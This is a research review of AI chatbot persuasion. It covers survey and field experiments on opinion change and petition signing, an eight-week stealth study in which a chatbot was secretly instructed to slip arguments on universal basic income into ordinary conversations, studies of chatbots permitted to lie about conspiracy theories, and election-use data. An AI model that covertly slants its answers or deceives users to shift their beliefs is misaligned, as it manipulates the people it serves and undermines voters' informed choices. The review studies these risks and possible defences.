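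In two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. These are percentages of people, unlike the shifts on a 100-point scale. Effects on more demanding actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of a cash bonus. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that raised money for it, though this effect depended partly on a single petition.

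The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and .18 across the eight strategies in the second. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7 points.

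These correlations are too imprecise to rule out a real connection. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of .05 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −.5 to .5, and the range for eight strategies is even wider. All eight strategies also increased signing by similar amounts, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The chatbots clearly changed both opinions and what people did, but the finding means that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions is a poor guide to which would be best at getting people to act.

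One likely reason is that, in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters without converting anyone. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, Trump's supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than with the pro-Harris one, and Harris's supporters showed a similar difference in the other direction. The results were weaker elsewhere, with no significant overall effect in Canada and an effect on only one candidate's supporters in Poland.

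Persistence also matters less for mobilisation. A signature or a donation counts even if the person loses interest the next day, whereas a voter has to stay persuaded until election day. Multiplying every effect by the fraction that lasts a month therefore underestimates AI's power to produce immediate actions.

### Combining the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (a standardised difference of 0.02). This result cannot establish whether AI persuades people, because the difference would be close to zero whether both were very persuasive or neither was.

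The results behind the average also vary a lot between studies, and most of the evidence is about older technology. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message rather than a conversation, and five of those seven used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Later experiments with better models in live conversation, such as those by Chen, Kalla and Le, found larger advantages for AI. An official who relied on the 2025 average today would probably underestimate what current chatbots can do in a conversation.

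The AI Trials Observatory, a review that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg began publishing in November 2026 and plan to keep updating, covers trials of how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. According to Velez and colleagues, it finds that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. This is compatible with the 0.02, because it measures how much AI changes people's beliefs, not whether a human would have changed them more.

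Some conversations have much smaller effects. In a working paper, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI use "deep canvassing", a long, emotional conversation that encourages people to take someone else's perspective. Among 1,108 Americans, it reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for policies that favour them by 0.14. The average of 0.45 is therefore a poor guess at the effect of a chatbot that uses another method or discusses another subject.

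Another synthesis, by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific consortium, examined how credible people find AI-generated misinformation rather than whether it changes their opinions. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* states that the evidence comprises 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible than in earlier studies, but were more sceptical of fake images and videos.

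Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, conclude from the panel's review that text is a more immediate danger than deepfakes. They add that the review may understate the danger of text, because most of the studies used static text and conversations are more persuasive. They are probably right about conversations, but a reader can find a false article credible without changing her opinion of anything important. The review gives reason to worry about whether people can recognise false text, but it provides much less evidence of how many votes that text would change.

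### The case for alarm

The best evidence for taking the danger seriously comes from contests between AI and skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They could earn a bonus for each conversation and up to £1,000 for the top performance. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive tenth.

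| Who argued | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly selected members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters still lost to the AI by about four points, even though they could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who started out opposed to the position being argued, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, although canvassers may be at a disadvantage when they have to type.

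The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This ability is less mysterious than some warnings suggest, but it is useful to a propagandist. A campaign cannot hire people who write that fast, and it could run any number of these AI conversations at once.

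AI can also persuade people to believe false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Chatbots allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people trusted the chatbot that promoted the theory more than the one that argued against it. Restricting access to the best commercial models would not solve the problem, because the selection method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 made a small open model, of the kind many people can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

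These results justify concern even if the public isn't gullible. A person can respond sensibly to a stream of plausible evidence and still end up with a false belief if someone else chose or invented the evidence. An expert who expects this to happen to other people could also expect it to happen to her.

In the same experiments, Costello and colleagues also found some defences. Instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, later corrections could reverse the damage, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These protections depend on whoever controls the model, so they are more useful against a user who misuses a commercial chatbot than against a government that runs its own.

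The case for alarm about elections depends mostly on whether people will have these conversations. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on the practical effect of AI persuasion. None of the contests with debaters tested it, because the researchers recruited the audience for both sides.

### How suspicion weakens the effect

Participants in most of these experiments had little reason to distrust the chatbot, but in real politics, opponents would give them one. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first saw a warning that the chatbot's training data leaned towards the opposing party, with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, next to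 a politician from that party.

Participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with one, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it. People who had seen the warning wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have become more combative rather than stopped listening.

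The real reduction may be somewhat larger than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just agreed with a misconception, and some of them would have given a lower rating the second time even without the conversation. The study had no control group that discussed something else, which would have measured this drop. If, for example, 0.20 points of the drop in each group had nothing to do with the conversation, the chatbot's effect was 1.00 points in one group and 0.66 in the other, a reduction of 34%.

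General warnings about AI can work at least as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested short warnings about AI, given before a persuasive conversation, in two experiments with 3,208 participants. The warnings reduced the chatbots' effect by 48% on average, without significantly lowering people's trust in AI overall. Forecasters who rely on experiments without warnings will therefore probably overestimate how much chatbots persuade people during a campaign in which politicians and journalists loudly accuse chatbots of bias.

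### What paid attention and immediate measurement leave open

Participants in these studies were paid to talk with a chatbot. The payment mostly explains why they started and matters less for how long they talked. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could stop after two turns and keep their full payment, but on average they continued for seven. Without payment, few people might choose to start such a conversation.

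The effect may also depend on who takes part. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested a single conversation about universal basic income with participants from Prolific, which also supplied the participants for many of the other studies. One model moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and another by 0.82. Registered voters who had spent twelve weeks using the researchers' own chatbot moved by 0.36 in a similar conversation. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the participants may explain only part of the gap. Still, results from Prolific alone could easily overstate the effect on the electorate.

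Most studies measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, when the arguments are still fresh. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after about a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found that roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. At those rates, an immediate effect of 9.4 points would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. That is still a considerable change from a nine-minute conversation, but it is less than half the figure that usually appears in headlines. Two measurements can't show whether the remaining effect would last a year or disappear in another month.

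Some of the immediate change may be politeness. Participants who have just read several hundred words in favour of a policy can guess what the researchers hope to find and may feel pressure to agree. The comparison group has a neutral conversation, so it doesn't face the same pressure. Politeness is a less likely explanation for the petition signatures, because people gave their names and email addresses to a real organisation, or for the opinion changes that persisted after a month. It could still inflate the effects measured on the day of the conversation.

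Wardle (2026) notes that research on using AI to counter false beliefs has mostly treated persuasion as a short-term change of attitude in a randomised trial. In everyday life, a person who leaves a conversation with a new opinion goes back to friends, news and campaigns that may argue against it. Experiments with a single chatbot and no opposing arguments cannot measure how much of the effect would last under those conditions.

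These experiments measure effects on opinions, which are not the same as harm. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot may have as large an effect when it talks someone into a conspiracy theory as when it talks them out of one. Anyone who uses these results to estimate risk also has to judge who will control the chatbots and what those people will want others to believe.

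## AI persuasion in ordinary use and in elections

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, so it could promote a political cause just by changing the chatbot's hidden instructions. This possibility became more concrete in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those insertions were too crude to escape notice. In their stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues tested what a subtler effort could achieve among people who used a chatbot for their own purposes.

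### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, partly through paid tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

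- 1,106 people used an ordinary version of the chatbot.
- 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.
- 632 people used the ordinary version and then had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

Every participant earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The chatbot had secret instructions to raise UBI only when a conversation had already turned to subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Someone who asked how to save money after losing a job, for example, might get ordinary advice followed by a brief remark that UBI would help people in that position.

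| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote (95% interval) | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words in sentences that named UBI, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

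The stealth effect was small compared with the overt one, but it could still matter in a close election. The interval for the yes-or-no vote includes both no effect and a shift of nearly 4 points, which would change the result of many close races. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against an effect near the size of the overt one than against one large enough to change a close race.

The 1-point estimate already accounts for users who never saw the arguments, but it applies only to regular users of the chatbot. If a quarter of voters regularly used one company's chatbot, a 1-point shift among them would shift the whole electorate by a quarter of a point. On a ballot question where each vote gained by one side is lost by the other, the margin would change by half a point.

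### Why stealth persuasion did so little

The chatbot had few chances to argue about UBI, which came up in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, or about two of the roughly 65 each person had. Exposure also built up slowly, reaching 60% of the group only after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

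Low reach explains only part of the tenfold difference from the overt conversation. The chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing for its assigned side, so only about half the group encountered an argument for that side. This accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of five is the difference between the effect on the people reached, about 0.07 SD, and the overt conversation's 0.36 SD. Even if the hidden arguments had reached every user, their effect would probably have been much smaller than that of an overt conversation. An expert who started from the survey experiments and corrected only for reach would still have overestimated the danger of this kind of stealth persuasion by a factor of about five.

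A passing remark is a weaker message than a long argument, but timing may also explain part of that factor of five. Participants answered the questions about UBI immediately after the overt conversation, whereas many in the stealth group had last read an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. People who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else, so Velez and colleagues caution against treating this as a causal effect.

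The overt effect would probably have faded too. If about 40% of it remained after a month, as in the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.36 SD would shrink to about 0.14 SD, only twice the stealth effect on the people reached. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have measured this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

People who had more of these conversations did not seem to be persuaded more. The researchers used each participant's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect was no larger in the top third. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect that built up over time.

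This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't work, because the number of persuasive conversations varied little between participants. The average person in the stealth group had about 1.2 of them and moved by 0.034 SD, or roughly 0.03 SD per conversation. If every conversation added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment also can't show what would happen to someone who heard the same argument twice a day for a year.

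An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a slanted chatbot has more influence when users discuss the subject it is slanted on. In July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had secretly instructed it to argue to a random half that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later. By nine weeks, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

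A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is in a similar position to these participants. The voter has already raised the subject, so the chatbot can slant its whole answer rather than a sentence or two. A company that wanted to influence an election might therefore achieve more by biasing its chatbot's answers to political questions than by inserting politics into other conversations.

### What a determined company could achieve

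Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas. UBI also comes up naturally in conversations about money and work. Payment and the suggested topics gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade than it would normally have. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

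Other features probably made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. A company could do that training, and could also feed its chatbot biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what stealth persuasion could do.

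A more forceful effort would be easier to notice. Even the restrained version made people in the stealth group slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The overt conversation increased the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD. Outsiders could also detect stealth persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

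The commercial penalty is less certain than the risk of detection. People in the stealth group said they were less willing to keep using the chatbot, but they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. They also had no long-term reason to keep using the platform, which belonged to a university. Someone whose work and personal history are stored in a commercial chatbot might tolerate a slight bias rather than switch.

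Chatbots may also influence people without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five AI models and looked for 40 persuasive techniques in the replies. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of human Reddit comments on the same questions. But the most common technique was an appeal to logic, so a reply that gave reasons for its advice would count. The results do not show that any reader changed their mind. An expert who treated them as a measure of influence would conclude that nearly every AI reply persuades its reader.

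### How often voters consult chatbots

For most of the year, people rarely discuss elections with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, people asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. On the platform used in the stealth experiment, 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms.

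A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users. If elections came up at random in 0.51% of conversations, a person who had ten conversations a week would have about a one-in-three chance of discussing elections at least once in eight weeks. The true share of users is probably lower, because people interested in politics return to the subject repeatedly. They also tend to have the firmest opinions, so the voters who talk to chatbots about politics most may be the hardest to persuade.

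Surveys suggest moderate use of chatbots for information. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, while 13% used them to get news. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to encounter AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. These summaries reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot, so counting only chatbot conversations will underestimate AI's reach.

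Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. An expert who estimated reach from the September figure would therefore have greatly underestimated it on Election Day. Persuasion that day also needs to last only until the person votes, so the fading of effects over weeks offers little protection.

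Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters in these contests often know little about the choices and have heard few competing arguments, so a chatbot's answer could influence them more. An accurate national estimate of AI's influence could therefore be too low for a local judge's race.

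*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* quotes a New York Times report about people who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat, Taylor, who asked Claude how to vote in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt lost.

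Taylor had already decided what she wanted and asked only how to achieve it. By answering such questions, a chatbot could change many votes without changing anyone's political opinions, and an experiment that measured only opinions would not detect its influence. That influence may be beneficial, since a voter with accurate information about a race can make a choice that better reflects her goals.

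### The cost of buying an audience

Political campaigns do not own popular chatbots, so they would have to pay to bring people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining one vote in this way and compared it with the cost of a video advertisement on YouTube. They divided the cost of reaching a person by the share of people reached who would still support the campaign's position about a month later:

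| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, with an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the later journal version gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots. Chatbots therefore seem cheaper than advertisements, but this depends on very different assumptions about how much of each one's effect would survive in the real world. The video and the chatbot each had a lasting effect of about 5 points in the survey experiment. Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the video's effect would survive, the lowest estimate in their survey of experts, but that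 all of the chatbot's effect would.

The comparison reverses if the video keeps 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate. The video would then have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per vote, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, the cheapest chatbot vote would cost over $340. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the chatbot, to see how serious the danger could be. Quoting $48 against $100 without those assumptions presents a cautious upper estimate of the danger as a finding that AI is twice as cost-effective.

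Even on these assumptions, campaigns would struggle to find enough people willing to talk to a chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that persuaded 5% of them would gain only 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes on the lowest estimate of the video's effect, or 294,000 on the median estimate. On Meta, so few people took up the paid offer that the chatbot gained only about 0.044 votes for every 100 people who saw the offer, compared with 0.05 for every 100 YouTube viewers on the lowest estimate.

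Low voter interest in chatbot conversations is a bigger obstacle than money. The 57,000 votes that Chen and colleagues calculated for a Meta campaign shown to 130 million adults would cost a few million dollars, while Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) puts spending on the 2024 US elections at more than $15 billion. Campaigns with that much money would buy more chatbot conversations at these prices if enough voters wanted them. The estimate could therefore rise quickly if people became used to discussing politics with chatbots, even if the chatbots became no more persuasive.

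### Ordinary campaigning as a benchmark

Ordinary campaigning rarely wins votes for candidates in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on contact such as canvassing and advertising, and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. An estimate of cost per vote based on support for a tuition policy could therefore be far too low for a presidential campaign.

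These results also suggest a baseline for what to expect from a chatbot that argues for a candidate. Most canvassers change nobody's vote in a general election, even though they meet voters in person. Chatbots have changed candidate preferences in survey experiments, though only by a few points in the 2024 US presidential race. Some of their advantage over canvassers may be real, since a chatbot can supply far more information, but some of it may fade before election day.

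Some voters can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how the organisation Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade. In one state, directing canvassers to those voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition. A company that runs a chatbot could run similar experiments on its own users at very little cost. Tailoring the argument to each person has added little in AI experiments, but choosing which people to approach could matter more.

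### The 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, some public figures predicted dramatic effects from AI. Tech Policy Press quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, describing AI deepfakes of politicians as "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. Simon and Altay quote another warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They also cite a large survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

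The predicted catastrophe did not happen. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, and Trump shared a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results. Simon and Altay conclude that politicians' own lies and violations of norms mattered much more than AI.

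Simon and Altay argue that this should not have been a surprise. Party loyalty, social identity and economic circumstances shape how people vote, and a new message has to compete with all of these and reach people who already see more information than they can pay attention to. Removing political advertisements from users' social media feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election had no detectable effect on their turnout or on how favourably they viewed the candidates. Simon and Altay see no reason why the same kinds of message should become much more powerful because AI produced them.

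Simon and Altay's argument about reach has held up better than their argument that people resist persuasion. The stealth experiment and the Meta advertisements both confirmed that few people encounter AI's political arguments in ordinary use. Experiments have also supported their doubts about personalised messages. However, people who talk with a persuasive chatbot change their views more than Simon and Altay's account of stubborn voters suggests. Most of the 2024 predictions were about fake images and targeted messages rather than conversations, so their failure is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

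Simon later addressed the conversational experiments in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He accepts that chatbots can persuade people but points out that the participants were paid to talk to them. He expects voters to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already discount politicians and news outlets they distrust. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will erode trust in institutions. That could happen even if AI persuaded nobody, so evidence of weak persuasion would not make it less likely.

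Simon and Altay suggest that the third-person effect may explain why fears about AI and elections are so common. They base this on research about the public and do not measure whether the people who made the predictions thought they were harder to persuade than others. Jourová, for example, could have expected deepfakes to fool her as well. The AI researchers in the survey expressed concern but did not predict that manipulation would decide an election in 2024.

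### The 2026 midterms and the limits of uneventful elections

So far, evidence from the November 2026 midterms covers how people used AI, not whether it changed their votes. Anthropic reports that misuse of Claude remained rare. In September, about 0.002% of conversations, or around five in the sample of 250,000, included requests that broke its election rules. Anthropic is evaluating its own safeguards, and its figures cover only Claude, so they would not include a campaign that ran an open model on its own computers.

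Independent data on campaigns' use of AI are also limited. Researchers writing for Brookings have worked with an association of political consultants to build the AI Political Archive, a collection of AI-generated campaign material. They were motivated partly by stories about deepfakes that they considered exaggerated, and they wanted to include local as well as national races. An archive like this can show what campaigns produced, but measuring the material's effect on voters would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not.

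The absence of a visible effect is strong evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against small ones. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that AI shifted an election by 5 points, half a point or a twentieth of a point. She thinks there is a 5% chance that a shift of 5 points would go unnoticed, a 95% chance for half a point and a 99% chance for a twentieth of a point. If nobody notices a shift, the probability of the largest one falls from 33% to about 3%. The other two remain almost equally likely, at close to 50% each, although one is ten times as large as the other.

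A shift of half a percentage point in a yes-or-no vote would be very hard to detect, even with an experiment. A simple experiment would need roughly 157,000 people in each group to detect it four times out of five, and only 2,566 people completed the final survey in the stealth experiment. A real election has no control group, and changes in the economy, the candidates and turnout can all move the result by more than half a point. If both sides use AI, their effects can also cancel out.

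An uneventful election also provides little evidence about methods that nobody used. As far as anyone knows, no major AI company tried to swing the 2024 elections by secretly instructing its chatbot to favour a candidate, so those elections give no reason to think such an attempt would fail. The stealth experiment is better evidence on this point than any number of elections without such an attempt.

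Past elections become less informative as more people use chatbots. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use of Anthropic's products in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. On Election Day in 2026, it made up more than 5% of American conversations with Claude. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier ones cover weeks rather than a single day and include software that other companies built with Anthropic's models. But far more people now use chatbots, and newer models have outperformed campaign videos that older models only matched.

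Some political scientists still expect change to be limited. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to see little political news and that large, lasting changes in opinion will remain difficult. It also predicts that AI will matter more where it lets groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and where governments control the technology and can build their preferred account of events into it. American elections are a poor test of the effects of government control, because voters can compare several companies' chatbots with one another and with a free press.

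## Possible sources of error in risk estimates and how to correct each

The third-person effect is one of several errors that can distort an estimate of the danger from AI persuasion. Some errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so an expert who makes one of each kind may still come close to the truth. Each error leaves different evidence and needs a different correction.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Evidence that an expert is making it | Correction |
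|---|---|---|---|
| Overrating other people's gullibility | Too high | Her forecast for one conversation exceeds the measured effect | Show her experimental results for the public and for people like her |
| Assuming that a message reaches nearly everyone | Too high | Her forecast of reach exceeds what usage data show | Use data on how often people discuss the subject with chatbots |
| Applying survey results to everyday use | Usually too high | Her estimate matches survey experiments but exceeds field experiments | Start from field experiments on similar messages |
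| Having an incentive to alarm or reassure | Either | Her public statements differ from forecasts she makes for a reward | Reward accuracy and have outsiders repeat the tests |
| Underrating future models | Too low | Her forecasts for earlier models were too low | Repeat the same test on each new model |
| Underrating her own susceptibility | Too low, if she judges others by herself | Chatbots move people like her more than she predicted | Include experts and officials in experiments |

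### Gullibility and reach

Suppose an expert predicts that one openly persuasive conversation would raise support for universal basic income (UBI) by 40 percentage points. Velez and colleagues measured a rise of 21 points, so she thinks people are almost twice as persuadable as they are. This could be a third-person effect, but only if she expects the conversation to influence her less than other people.

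*Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an American study in which people thought they would use ChatGPT more critically than others and benefit from it more. This suggests the self-other gap extends to chatbots, but the participants were members of the public with no particular expertise in persuasion.

An expert can judge correctly how persuadable people are and still overestimate how many of them a chatbot will reach, especially if she generalises from a subject that comes up often. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, which gave the chatbot openings to mention UBI. Only 0.3% were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. If subjects came up at random, about 18% of people would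 have discussed immigration and fewer than 3% would have discussed abortion. The true shares are probably lower, because the same people return to the same subjects. A company that wanted to change views on abortion would have to bring it up in unrelated conversations, where users would be more likely to notice.

### A million voters

Suppose a million people are voting yes or no on universal basic income. An official reads that one conversation with a chatbot raised support by 21 percentage points, applies this to everyone and concludes that AI could change 210,000 votes. If she had used the estimate for eight weeks of stealth persuasion, 1 percentage point, her figure would have been 10,000. The 95% interval around this smaller figure runs from 16,000 votes lost to 37,000 gained, so it includes zero.

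Both calculations assume that all million voters use the chatbot as regularly as the study's paid participants did, survey answers turn into votes, the effect lasts until election day, and nobody argues for the other side. They also assume that every voter initially disagrees with the company, because the researchers had the chatbot argue against each participant's existing view. If half the voters already agreed with the company, it would have only 500,000 people to win over, and the two figures would fall to about 105,000 and 5,000.

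The difference between 210,000 and 10,000 comes from how the message reaches people:

| Assumption | Votes changed |
|---|---|
| Everyone has an openly persuasive conversation (21 pp) | 210,000 |
| Only 51% of people have that conversation | 107,000 |
| The same 51% instead read brief remarks during ordinary use (about 2 pp each) | 10,000 |

The last step also includes the effect of time, since many people in the stealth group had read the remarks weeks before the survey.

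None of these steps involves a belief about how gullible voters are. The researchers randomly assigned people from the same pool, so the two groups were equally persuadable on average. If the official had used the stealth estimate but thought the public twice as persuadable as it is, she would have predicted 20,000 votes, an error of 10,000. Choosing the wrong kind of experiment led to an error of 200,000. To make an error that large by misjudging persuadability alone, she would have to think the public 21 times as persuadable as it is. That multiple is uncertain because the estimate of 1 percentage point is imprecise, and on the study's full attitude scale overt and stealth persuasion differed about tenfold.

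A belief that the public is gullible could still have led her to the wrong experiment. Someone who thinks people believe whatever they read may expect a passing remark to persuade them as much as a long argument would. Asking her why she chose the 21-percentage-point figure would help show whether the error came from this belief or from unfamiliarity with the research.

The correction for everyday use also depends on the subject. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Researchers instructed an AI to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, and the AI was least effective on health, so the official cannot apply the ratio between overt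 and stealth persuasion on UBI to every other issue. King also cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### Incentives to alarm or reassure

Some people gain from making AI persuasion sound dangerous, and others from making it sound harmless. A journalist may attract more readers with an alarming story, and a researcher may get funding more easily for work on a serious threat. A company that sells chatbots has a reason to tell customers that its product will not manipulate them.

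OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk shows how hard motives are to judge. A critic told Fortune (2025) that the company might be "simply focused on chasing revenues". A safety researcher outside OpenAI told the magazine the decision seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon. The critic may be right, but OpenAI would have that motive whether or not persuasion was dangerous. Others can check the argument about testing without knowing anyone's motives.

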